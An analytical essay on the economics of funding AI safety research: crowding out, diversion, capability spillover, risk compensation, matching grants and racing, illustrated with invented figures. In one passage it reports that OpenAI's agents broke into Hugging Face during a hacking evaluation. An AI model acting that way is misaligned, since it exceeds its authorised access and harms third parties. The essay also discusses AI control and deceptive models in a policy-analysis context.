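# Does Subsidizing AI Safety Research Shift the Balance Toward Safety? Fungibility, Crowding Out and Capability Spillover

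## What a safety subsidy can change, and three ways it can fail

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended), monitoring, security, and evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves). Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Developers, meaning the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do both. Outside funders are governments, philanthropies and other bodies that pay for safety research without profiting from it. Their money is a subsidy, and it is natural to assume that each dollar buys a dollar's worth of extra safety research.

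The economic case for a safety subsidy rests on the idea of a public good, something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not deplete. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. A company that invests in safety bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads to everyone, including its rivals. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, and total spending ends up too low. This should also concern an outside funder. If developers underspend because they can rely on other people's safety work, a funder who supplies more of that work gives them more to rely on.

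### Who pays, and in what form

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tallies giving by thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small grant-maker and warns that many of its figures are best guesses. By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $409m in 2025 and expects to give about $1bn in 2026. Expected giving for 2026 across all thirteen adds up to roughly $1.85bn, but this counts some money twice because funders give through one another. A good part of the total also pays for training courses, career changes and policy work, so less goes to safety research itself.

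Most of this money takes the form of cash grants, which at Coefficient run from $12,000 to $160m. Funders can also give compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia committed compute that it valued at $250m, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Developers can give outside researchers free or early access to a model, or a funder can pay for their use of one, as Mercor offers to do through its $5m safety fund. Governments make grants too, such as the awards of about $1.5m for a year's work that university teams receive from AI Forge, a joint programme of the American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Governments can also subsidize research through tax credits, which take a fraction of a company's research spending off its tax bill. An ordinary research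 credit covers both safety and capability research.

The terms of payment matter as much as the form. A lump-sum grant is fixed regardless of what the recipient spends. A matching grant is proportional to the recipient's own spending on safety research, so it reduces what the recipient pays for each additional dollar of that research. Either can carry a maintenance-of-effort condition, which requires the recipient to keep its own spending at or above an earlier level.

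Some outside funders have ties to AI companies or also support capability progress. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250m in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pool of more than £27m whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10m into AI safety in 2025, but its wider AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and faster capability progress. A donor who covers part of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme may free the foundation's own money for its other AI work.

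### How the money leaks

That possibility is an example of fungibility, the degree to which money or compute given for one purpose frees or becomes resources for another. Compute inside an AI developer is almost completely fungible. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Chips donated for safety research join the same pool. The important measure is therefore additionality, the safety work that would not exist without the subsidy.

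Three different things can eat into additionality or undo its value.

Diversion means using the subsidized resource itself for something other than its stated purpose. For example, a laboratory might win GPU-hours (each is an hour's use of one AI chip) to study deception in language models, then use some of them to raise its model's coding scores. An audit can catch this in principle, but Gan notes that while a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or only runs one, telling safety research from capability research is harder.

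Crowding out happens when a subsidy for something leads others to spend less of their own money on it, even if no one misuses the subsidy. A developer might receive a grant and trim its own safety budget. A developer that receives nothing might read the results a subsidized non-profit publishes and decide against hiring a team to do the same work. The displacement rate measures this effect as the fall in a developer's own safety spending per dollar of outside safety funding. A rate of zero means developers spend what they would have spent anyway, and a rate of one means outside money replaces theirs dollar for dollar. The rate doesn't measure where the freed money goes. That money could fund capability research, but it could also go to serving customers or be saved.

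Outside funders can also crowd out one another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists commitments to the non-profit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. If any one of them had declined, the rest might have covered part of the gap. In that case, part of its grant in effect paid for whatever the others did with the money they saved.

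Displacement is most likely where developers have their own reasons to do the work, for instance because customers will not buy a model that misbehaves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews companies' safety research and analyzes their incentives to judge which kinds of research they are likely to pursue. A funder can use these findings to look for work that companies are likely to leave undone.

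Capability spillover occurs when research funded as safety research also advances capabilities. It can happen even when the money is spent as intended and developers don't cut their own safety spending. Blomquist and colleagues call the underlying problem safety-capability entanglement, meaning that some safety measures advance capabilities and some need advanced capabilities before anyone can apply them. An audit that traced every GPU-hour to a real safety project would not detect spillover. Spillover also differs from safetywashing, which is presenting capability progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) attributes part of that practice to public relations, as when a company tries to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with general capability. Spillover can happen by accident in honest safety work.

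Risk compensation differs from all of these because it can occur even when no budget changes. It means taking more risk because a safeguard has improved, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. According to Gan, Anthropic discloses in its registration statement that it has held some models back, or restricted access to them at first, to give its safeguards time to catch up. If so, better safety measures should bring some releases forward. That may be sensible, since the safeguard and the stronger model arrive together, but a funder cannot count the whole improvement in safeguards as a fall in risk. Competition complicates this further. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a formal model of two competitors who divide their effort between safety and performance. In some cases, the safest outcome in the model comes from subsidizing neither competitor's compute.

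### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An outside funder spends $100m on safety research. Recipients divert $10m of it to capability work, leaving $90m for safety. Developers see more safety research being done elsewhere and cut their own safety spending by $40m, a displacement rate of 0.4. They move $30m of that to capabilities and spend the other $10m on something else, such as serving customers. Safety work therefore rises by $50m. A fifth of this additional work helps capabilities as much as the same money spent on capability research would have, which is equivalent to another $10m of capability spending.

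| | Safety research | Capability research | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy spent as intended | +$90m | | |
| Diversion | | +$10m | |
| Crowding out | −$40m | +$30m | +$10m |
| Capability spillover | | +$10m | |
| Net change | +$50m | +$50m | +$10m |

The bottom row adds up to $110m because the $10m of spillover counts as both safety work and capability work. The calculation applies the one-fifth rate only to the net $50m, on the assumption that the safety work developers dropped would have spilled over at the same rate.

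So a $100m safety subsidy has helped safety and capabilities by equal amounts. Whether it has shifted the balance towards safety depends on what "balance" means, and people who argue about safety funding often mean different things by it.

One measure of the balance is safety's share of total research spending. Suppose the world was spending $1bn a year on safety research and $20bn on capability research before the subsidy, and each rose by $50m afterwards. Safety's share would go from 4.8% (1/21) to about 5.0% (1.05/21.1), so the balance would improve by this measure. Another measure is the gap between capability and safety spending, which would stay at $19bn, so by that measure the balance would not change.

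At higher displacement rates, a subsidy can widen the gap between capabilities and safety while still raising safety's share. If the displacement rate is *r* and everything else in the example stays fixed, safety gains 90 − 100*r* and capabilities gain 28 + 55*r*, in millions of dollars. (The 28 is the $10m of diversion plus a fifth of the $90m; each additional dollar of displacement sends 75 cents to capabilities and removes 20 cents of spillover.) The gap narrows only if *r* is below 0.4. Safety's share rises if *r* is below about 0.86, because safety starts from such a small base that almost any addition to it is proportionally larger than the gain to capabilities. Between those two rates, one analyst can correctly report that the subsidy improved the balance, using the share, and another that it worsened the balance, using the gap.

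*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses a proportional standard, under which safety researchers improve safety "differentially" when they raise the ratio of safety to capabilities. This ratio compares how safe models are with what they can do. It does not compare budgets, and a research budget can grow by 5% and yield nothing. But the same reasoning applies to budgets, and it explains why a project that raises safety and general capability together does not count as differential progress. Such a project may make a model safer or more dangerous overall, and you can't tell which from the safety score alone.

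The remaining measure is whether safety is sufficient for the level of capability that developers have reached, whatever the ratio or gap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a toy model of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, technical safety research extends a "safety range", the span of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while frontier research pushes out the capability frontier. The danger begins when the frontier moves outside the safety range. On this measure, $50m of extra safety work could matter a great deal if it completes a method that developers need for their next model, or hardly at all if the missing method is ten years away.

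*Against racing to AGI* argues that when developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so less safety research gets done before the next level arrives. Measured in time, the invented subsidy looks better than the unchanged gap suggests. Fifty million dollars is about eighteen days of the world's safety spending in the example, but less than one day of its capability spending. If the two kinds of research progress roughly in line with their budgets, the subsidy moves safety forward by much more time than it moves capabilities forward. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because a single safety method that turns out to make models much more useful could be worth far more to capabilities than a fifth of what it cost.

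Of the three measures, sufficiency is the most directly related to whether anyone is harmed, but it is also the hardest to observe. The share is a reasonable proxy when nobody knows how much safety research is enough. The dollar gap is the weakest measure because a dollar of safety research does not offset a dollar of capability research.

### The comparison nobody can see

Every number in the example describes the difference between what happens with the subsidy and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. In an invented example we can make up the counterfactual, but a real funder sees only what happens with the grant.

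Growth makes crowding out harder to detect. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33bn in the first half of 2025 to $8.95bn in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In a company growing that fast, crowding out would almost never look like a cut. For example, a developer's safety budget might rise from $200m to $300m in a year when it would have reached $340m without outside funding. The outside money would have displaced $40m, but the accounts would show a 50% increase. Small subsidies would also be hard to trace. At the rate of early 2026, $100m covers about two days of Anthropic's compute bill, so the effect of a subsidy that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in the budget.

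The accounts contain little detail. Anthropic gives no figure for its safety spending in a draft of its prospectus, although it tells investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of the draft. Anthropic has separately reported that safety took 6% of its AI research and development compute in one sample week in July. That is more than most outsiders know about any developer. But the figure rests on best-effort labels, as Gan points out, and a single week cannot show how spending responds to a subsidy, so it does not reveal a displacement rate.

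There is also no obvious comparison group. Economists who study subsidies like to compare companies that received one with similar companies that did not, but only a handful of AI developers exist, and published safety research reaches all of them at once. Funders also tend to give more when AI looks more dangerous, which is when developers have reason to spend more on safety, so the two budgets can rise together even while one partly replaces the other. Even a perfect record of spending would not show how much work the money bought, because a grant that bids up the salaries of scarce researchers raises total spending without adding a researcher.

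No controlled study of an AI safety subsidy appears to exist, so the evidence is indirect. Economic models of budgets and of racing can show when a subsidy loses some of its effect, but not how much it loses. Studies of research subsidies, foreign aid and charitable grants measure the size of the loss, but the recipients are not AI developers. More direct evidence comes from developers' disclosures, benchmark studies that compare safety scores with capability scores, the histories of particular safety methods, and the records of grant programmes, but none of it shows what would have happened without the subsidy.

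## Models of a developer's budget: when outside money replaces its own

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model of how a subsidy loses its effect. In the model, people each divide an income between private consumption and gifts to a public good, such as a park. Each person cares how large the park is but not who paid for it, and decides what to give while taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. The size of the park is the sum of everyone's gifts plus the government's contribution, written *G* in *Public Goods*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the model.

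Under weak assumptions, these decisions have exactly one equilibrium. A small transfer of wealth between two people who both give leaves the park the same size, because the one who lost $10 gives $10 less and the one who gained it gives $10 more. Similarly, if the government taxes each donor $10 and spends the money on the park, each donor cuts their voluntary gift by $10 because they have already paid that much through the tax. The result fails when a transfer or tax is large enough to change who gives, for instance when the tax exceeds what someone was giving.

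### A developer with $10bn to spend

An AI developer can take the place of the donor. Suppose it splits a $10bn budget between safety and capabilities, and values total safety work regardless of who paid for it. Suppose also that it has Cobb-Douglas preferences, ranking outcomes by *S*^0.05 × *C*^0.95, where *S* is total safety work and *C* is capability spending. A developer with these preferences always spends 5% of its resources on safety and 95% on capabilities. With no outside money, that is $500m on safety and $9.5bn on capabilities. The figures are invented, although 5% is close to Anthropic's reported 6% of research compute.

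An outside funder now pays for $100m of safety work that can perfectly replace in-house work. The developer can't spend this money on chips, but it can cut its own safety budget by up to $100m, so the outside work is as good to it as cash. It behaves as if it had $10.1bn and wants 5% of that, or $505m, in safety work. Since the funder covers $100m of that, the developer pays for $405m itself and moves the other $95m to capabilities. The funder spent $100m and added $5m of safety work, a displacement rate of 0.95. Safety's share of total spending is still 5%, and the dollar gap between capabilities and safety grew by $90m.

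The displacement rate of 0.95 is one minus the share of an additional dollar that the developer would put into safety, so it doesn't depend directly on the size of the developer's safety budget. A developer that would put $200m of an additional $1bn into safety has a displacement rate of 0.8, even if safety were 5% of its total budget.

Displacement stops when the developer has nothing left to withdraw. The developer spends $500m of its own money on safety, minus 95 cents for each outside dollar, so its spending reaches zero at about $526m of outside funding. At that point total safety work has risen by only $26m. Every outside dollar after that adds a full dollar, so a $1bn subsidy doubles total safety work to $1bn. A funder who can't get past the threshold in one area might do better in another where developers spend little, because outside money can't displace more than developers were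 spending.

The effect also depends on where the money comes from. If a government taxed the developer $100m and spent the proceeds on safety research, the developer would have $9.9bn of its own and $100m of safety work done for it. It would still want $500m of safety work in total, so it would pay for $400m itself and spend the other $9.5bn on capabilities. Total spending on safety and capabilities would be the same as without the tax. The philanthropic subsidy adds $5m to safety spending because the money comes from outside the industry.

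Adding developers makes displacement worse if they all benefit from the same research. When three such developers each rely on what the other two publish, total safety work comes to about $517m, only slightly more than a single developer would pay for alone. A $100m grant then raises that total by only $1.7m.

### Paying part of the bill

A matching grant lowers the price of safety work, so the developer responds to it differently than to a lump-sum grant. Suppose the funder covers 20% of the developer's safety bill. The developer still devotes 5% of its budget, or $500m, to safety, but that is now 80% of the bill. Total safety spending is therefore $625m, of which the subsidy provides $125m, and capabilities spending does not change. A lump-sum grant of the same $125m would have added about $6m to safety spending.

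A funder could go further and cover 20% of only the safety spending above the original $500m. The developer would then spend $595m of its own money, and the subsidy would cost about $24m.

| Policy ($m) | Cost to funder | Developer's own safety spending | Total safety work | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Lump sum | 100 | 405 | 505 | 9,595 |
| Lump sum at the threshold | 526 | 0 | 526 | 10,000 |
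| Large lump sum | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% of all safety spending | 125 | 500 | 625 | 9,500 |
| 20% of spending above $500m | 24 | 595 | 619 | 9,405 |

To get the apparent bargain in the last row, the funder has to know what the developer would have spent anyway. Last year's spending is a poor guide if the company is growing fast, and a developer that expects the scheme has a reason to keep its baseline low.

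Both price subsidies also give a developer a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. The developer in the example has $9.5bn of capability work, and if it described 5% of that as safety, it would collect another $95m from the 20% scheme without doing anything new. A lump-sum grant for a named project does not create this incentive.

The 20% subsidy is fully effective only if the Cobb-Douglas form also holds. If a developer needs safety and capability work in nearly fixed proportions, cheaper safety work mostly saves it money, and the price subsidy increases safety work little more than a lump sum would.

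### Relaxing the assumptions

Donors in the 1986 model get nothing from the act of giving. James Andreoni proposed in 1990 that people also enjoy giving, which he called a warm glow. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, also by Andreoni, then tested in the laboratory the prediction that a tax towards the public good makes no difference. Crowding out was incomplete, and subjects who paid the tax were significantly more cooperative.

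A company can benefit from its own safety work in ways that outside work can't match, by advertising it, recruiting with it and keeping the expertise in-house. Suppose the developer's 5% weight on safety is half for total safety work and half for the work it does itself. The $100m grant then reduces its own spending to about $457m instead of $405m, and the displacement rate is 0.43 instead of 0.95. How a company's board would divide that weight is unknown, and experiments on warm glow in individuals don't help much in estimating it.

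Outside work may also be a poor substitute for in-house work. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) models citizens who value different public goods differently, and finds that in that case government contributions do not displace private ones dollar for dollar. Suppose each outside dollar meets only 50 cents' worth of the developer's own safety needs. The developer then cuts its spending by $47.5m, and the grant adds $52.5m of work. At 20 cents, the grant adds $81m. The difficulty for the funder is that a developer may place a low value on outside work for either of two reasons. The work may address a danger that the developer has no commercial reason to address, which is a good reason to fund it, or it may be work that no developer would ever use.

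Some outside research makes in-house work more productive instead of replacing it. A non-profit might publish a better method for detecting deception that lets the developer's own team accomplish 25% more with the same staff and chips. In the model this has the same effect as the 20% price subsidy. The developer still spends $500m, which now buys what $625m would have bought before. Because the method is public, every developer that adopts it gets the same improvement. This is probably the strongest argument for funding tools and datasets over finished safety fixes. The caveat about fixed proportions applies here too, since management can shrink a team that has become more productive.

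A legal minimum on safety work can cause full displacement or prevent it, depending on whether outside work counts toward the minimum. Suppose the law requires $600m of safety work from a developer, more than it would choose to do. If outside work counts, a $100m grant lets the developer cut its own safety spending to $500m and move the other $100m to capabilities, so total safety work stays at $600m. If outside work doesn't count, the developer must still spend $600m, and the grant raises the total to $700m.

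The model also assumes that the developer knows about the outside work and decides after it. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* contrasts this with the case in which the developer sets its policy first and outsiders add to it, so the developer cannot offset their work. Real decisions fall between the two, since budgets respond to other people's work after a lag. Contributors also rarely know what the others want. Barbieri and Malueg extend the 1986 model to contributors with private information and show that crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one-for-one. If it is more, the subsidy reduces the total amount of the public good.

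### Would developers have done it anyway?

People who fund AI safety have begun to apply this reasoning to their own funding. In September 2026, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argued against much current safety funding. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

The author starts from the premise that companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, because it protects their brand and prevents harms that would lead to lawsuits or regulation. They will therefore fund safety until the next dollar spent on it earns as much as the next dollar spent on capabilities. That funding would already cover training models not to take harmful actions, so anyone who does this work or pays for it, inside a company or outside it, adds roughly nothing. The work even does slight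 harm, because it frees money that the company can use to race faster, though the author doesn't think this matters much, given how small safety budgets are.

This model is the $10bn developer example with a slightly stronger assumption, that a company buys safety only until it stops paying for itself. Extra resources then don't raise the amount it wants, so the displacement rate is one instead of 0.95. The same threshold applies, since a company that spends $20m on some kind of research can withdraw at most $20m from it. One could object that companies' real incentive is to release the next model as fast as possible, and that they would never have done the research themselves. If that's true, there is little company spending to displace, and outside funding adds more.

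The author concedes that commercial incentives for work relevant to catastrophic risk were quite low until recently, so this mistake has probably not distorted past funding much, and that some companies may spend more on safety than those incentives require. The author also concedes that people who care about the outcome may do the work better than people who chase good-looking metrics, and may stop a company from superficially fixing problems in ways that produce deceptive models.

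Timing deserves more weight than the post gives it. The post warns against funding work that might come out of a company within a couple of months, but an outside grant does finish such work those months sooner. The speedup is worth having if it gets the method ready before the release of a model that needs it, but worth very little if the company would have finished before the release anyway.

The author's other argument is that incidents prompt companies to invest in safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, as the evaluation organisation METR described in August. The author believes this gave companies much stronger reasons to invest in safety, and that the same pattern holds generally. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, which leads to more safety effort.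 That effort reduces warning signs, and awareness and effort then fall again, so safety effort stays near a set level, as if controlled by a thermostat. A funder who pays for work that prevents visible incidents therefore removes some of the pressure that would have produced the same work later. This could happen even if no company would have done that work at the time.

In the thermostat model, how much of a grant companies offset depends on how strongly people respond to incidents. Suppose that each extra dollar of total safety work prevents enough incidents for companies to cut their own effort by $4. If a $100m grant raises total safety work by *x*, then *x* = 100 − 4*x*, and the grant adds $20m. If companies cut only $1, it adds $50m. The offset is complete only if pressure keeps building for as long as incidents stay above a level that people tolerate, which is how a household thermostat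 works and roughly what the author has in mind. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth. The author acknowledges that the adjustment is delayed and jerky and that governments may do too little or too much. Binding rules passed after an incident also usually stay in place through quiet years, so preventing incidents reduces pressure on companies less after a rule passes than before.

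The author concludes that while AI systems can't yet take over the world, more warning signs would be welcome, so companies perhaps shouldn't yet adopt AI control, a set of measures meant to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Control becomes essential once models could take over without it. This plan requires someone to recognise the transition in time, and the author writes in a footnote, "I don't know when that point is. It could be soon." Control measures also take time to build and install, and the author isn't sure how much. If the estimate is wrong by six months, the result could be the catastrophe that the warning signs were supposed to prevent. Incidents also have victims, and the next one might not be small.

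The argument is more persuasive as advice about what to fund. Misalignment evaluations, which test for behaviour that a model's makers didn't intend, can produce warning signs as well as suppress them. Ambitious alignment research that would apply only to much later systems has little effect on this year's incidents. The author recommends policy advocacy and ways to verify treaties, and admits that companies would respond to advocacy too, by spending more on lobbying, but replies that this would at least cost them money and that the public doesn't trust them.

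Some people see displacement as a benefit. One proposal in online discussions of safety funding is that the US Department of Defense should do its own alignment research. Its supporter argues that making companies bear the whole cost of safety turns it into a burden that competes with their own progress, and makes them hostile to safety advocates and regulation. Government research would relieve them of that burden, and the supporter adds that companies could continue their own safety research alongside it. The budget model gives them little reason to do so. Under that model, the $100m subsidy in effect frees $95m for capabilities, so the political case for the proposal depends on what companies give in return.

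A developer gives up nothing in return for an unconditional lump sum. If a funder made the same $100m conditional on the developer accepting outside inspectors or dropping its opposition to a safety law, some displacement of the developer's own safety spending could be acceptable. There is also a practical limit to how much safety research a government could take over. Software developers have found security hard to add to a finished product, and safety research done far from the people building the models could run into the same problem.

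### Providers and the firms that build on their models

So far the developer has been a single decision-maker, but many AI products involve two companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency bears the cost of the mistake, but the provider has a reason to care about safety because it can charge more for access to a safer model.

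The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms decide how much further training to do, and finally compete for customers. Both the provider and the firms invest by adding training data. A firm's safety level is *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is its own data, *n* is the provider's data, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own. Each firm has a target safety level *k*ₘ, beyond which more data would cost more than it saved. It adds only enough data to reach that target, so *k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ).

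In an invented example, the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider trains on 400 units of data, they count as 20 and each firm adds 80. With 900 units, they count as 30 and each firm adds 70. The safety level is 100 in both cases. It rises only when the provider passes 10,000 units and the firms have stopped contributing. The $526m threshold follows the same pattern.

Whom to subsidize therefore depends on whether the firms are still investing in safety. If they are, subsidizing their safety work lowers its price, which raises their target and total safety. Subsidizing the provider while the firms are investing changes who does the work but not the level of safety, unless the subsidy is large enough for the provider's work alone to exceed the firms' target. Once the firms invest nothing, only subsidizing the provider increases safety.

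Tsoy's formula also shows how much the earlier result for price subsidies depended on the Cobb-Douglas form. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety data, a 20% subsidy raises the target by about 12%, compared with 25% under Cobb-Douglas preferences. For a firm that does $500m of safety work and gets nothing from a provider, total work rises to $559m. The firm pays $447m and the subsidy covers $112m, so the displacement rate is about 0.47.

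A subsidy to the provider can save money even when it doesn't raise safety. The provider's training benefits every firm, but the provider collects only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may train less than the industry as a whole would want. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could pay for part of such a subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. Fines and mandatory audits also raise safety investment without a subsidy, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

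The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice but excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety data reliably reduces accidents. For a funder worried about deceptive AI models, it is mainly useful as a warning that the recipient's suppliers and customers can undo a subsidy even if the recipient behaves perfectly.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar pair of companies and find that weak regulation can reduce safety, a worse outcome than full displacement. In their model, a general-purpose developer builds a system with some level of safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company serving hospitals, then improves it and takes it to market, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

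Suppose that without regulation the finished product would reach a safety level of 10, and that the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 9. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 9 whatever state it arrives in, so it can save money by handing over a less safe system. The specialist then raises safety to 9 and stops, leaving the product less safe than it would have been with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect in their model whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. It can happen when the rule targets the specialist or both companies, but never when it targets the developer alone. Strong enough minimums on both can raise safety and leave both companies better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will do less.

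Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In his model each firm raises safety to its own target with or without a rule, so a minimum below that target changes nothing. He attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and its lack of competition and bargaining among downstream companies. Neither model is backed by data, and it isn't clear which better describes the AI market.

The mechanism in the backfiring model can also work without a regulator. A funder that promises free safety testing and repairs for every AI model before release takes the specialist's role, and a developer that can count on the promise has a reason to hand over a less finished AI model. A maintenance-of-effort condition on the developer would work like a minimum set for the developer alone, which is the only kind of rule that never backfires in the backfiring model.

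## Models of risk-taking and racing: when more safety research buys more capability

A developer that leaves its safety budget unchanged may still respond to outside safety research by taking more risk, a response called risk compensation. The economist Philip Trammell isolates this response in *Notes on risk compensation* by modeling a single AI lab that does no safety work of its own. The lab sees how much safety work outsiders have done, then decides how capable a model to deploy.

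Economists worried about this behaviour long before AI. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and later studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, found strong evidence of the same effect. But many studies in other fields found that people offset safety improvements little or not at all. Trammell thinks this is partly because people take a long time to notice that something has become safer.

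### A single lab

In Trammell's model, an AI system either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or does no harm. He writes the probability of survival as *P* = exp(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is capability (how able the system is and how widely the lab deploys it) and *S* is the amount of safety work. Survival is certain if the lab deploys nothing (*C* = 0). The probability falls as capability increases and rises with more safety work.

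The lab gets a payoff of *C* + *k* if everyone survives and zero otherwise. The constant *k* is how much the lab's leaders value life without AI, compared with dying in the catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses *C* to maximize exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

Adding capability raises the payoff from surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab adds capability until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, even the first increase isn't worth the risk, so the lab deploys nothing. The table shows the lab's choice and the resulting odds for three values of *k*.

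| Safety work | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0 | *k* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1 | *C* = 0, survival 1.00 | *C* = 1, survival 0.37 | *C* = 2, survival 0.14 |
| *S* = 2 | *C* = 1, survival 0.61 | *C* = 2, survival 0.37 | *C* = 3, survival 0.22 |
| *S* = 4 | *C* = 3, survival 0.47 | *C* = 4, survival 0.37 | *C* = 5, survival 0.29 |

With *k* = 1, the lab's leaders prefer life without AI to extinction, which Trammell considers the typical case. Safety work then makes extinction more likely. When the amount of safety work, *S*, is 1, AI is too dangerous to be worth deploying and everyone survives. Doubling *S* to 2 makes deployment worthwhile, and doubling it again to 4 leads the lab to raise its capability from 1 to 3.

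With *k* = 0, the leaders think life without AI is as bad as extinction, and the lab exactly offsets any safety work outsiders do, so the chance of survival stays at about 37% (1/*e*). Safety work improves the odds only when *k* is negative, meaning the leaders would rather risk everyone's death than go without AI. Such a lab takes enormous risks from the start.

The lab gains from safety work in all three cases. With *k* = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, even as the odds of survival fall by half. So the work backfires for someone who puts more weight on survival than the lab does, but a funder who shared the lab's values would be pleased with it. One reader of Trammell's post thought lab leaders and outside safety researchers mainly disagree about how large the risks are, rather than about what they value. Trammell agreed that this matters but still expected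 their values to differ on average, for instance in how much they care about future generations.

### What makes safety work cheaper capability

Trammell explains the result with an analogy. If a government wants people to eat more carrots and pays for a better way of growing them, carrots get cheaper and people buy at least as many as before, but they might buy more or fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Doubling *S* lets the lab have twice the capability at the same odds of survival, so a funder who pays for safety research to increase survival is in effect subsidizing capability.

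This depends on the safety work being useful at every level of capability, especially at high levels. Suppose the lab has *k* = 1 and can release either a modest model with *C* = 1 or a powerful one with *C* = 3. At *S* = 2, the modest model gives a 61% chance of survival and an expected payoff of 1.21, while the powerful one gives 22% and 0.89, so the lab releases the modest one. If outside research doubles *S* for both models, the lab switches to the powerful one because its expected payoff is now higher (1.89 against 1.56), and survival falls to 47%. If the research doubles *S* only for the modest model, the lab still releases it and survival rises to 78%.

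Trammell therefore prefers safety work on systems that labs would deploy anyway, but subsidies for that work are also the most likely to displace developers' own spending. Work on far more powerful future systems avoids that problem but may persuade a lab to build them. Trammell acknowledges this tension, and a funder has to judge which problem is worse for a given project.

His model also assumes that the benefits of capability have no limit. If capability above *C* = 3 instead adds no benefit, then with *k* = 1, survival still falls from 100% at *S* = 1 to 47% at *S* = 4, but after that the lab has no reason to increase capability. Survival rises to 69% at *S* = 8 and 90% at *S* = 30, so the relation between safety work and survival is U-shaped. Aviation probably followed a similar pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly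 and fewer planes would crash than do today. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because reckless flying offers passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. A NASCAR driver, by contrast, can often gain a lot by going slightly faster.

It's unclear where AI developers are on this curve. Another reader argued that they have no "meaningful restraint" to give up, because they are already going about as fast as they can. If so, safety work can't speed them up, and its benefit isn't offset. Trammell largely accepted this for current systems, but expected risk compensation to grow stronger once AI promises enormous benefits at large risk. Anthropic has reported delaying releases, which suggests that at least one developer is already holding back somewhat.

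Compensation also takes time. If a new safeguard makes a stronger model acceptable, but the lab needs a year to train and release it, the existing model is safer for that year.

Mistaken beliefs can make the problem worse. Suppose the lab with *k* = 1 thinks that outsiders have done twice as much effective safety work as they really have. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − 1. At *S* = 2 it deploys a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the true chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. An evaluation that corrected the lab's belief would bring survival back to 61% without making any system safer. This is a strong argument for funding evaluations, though an evaluation would have the opposite effect if it showed an overcautious lab that its system was safer than the lab thought. Safetywashing can also mislead the company itself, and a company that believes its own inflated safety scores will take more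 risk.

### How much racing labs give back

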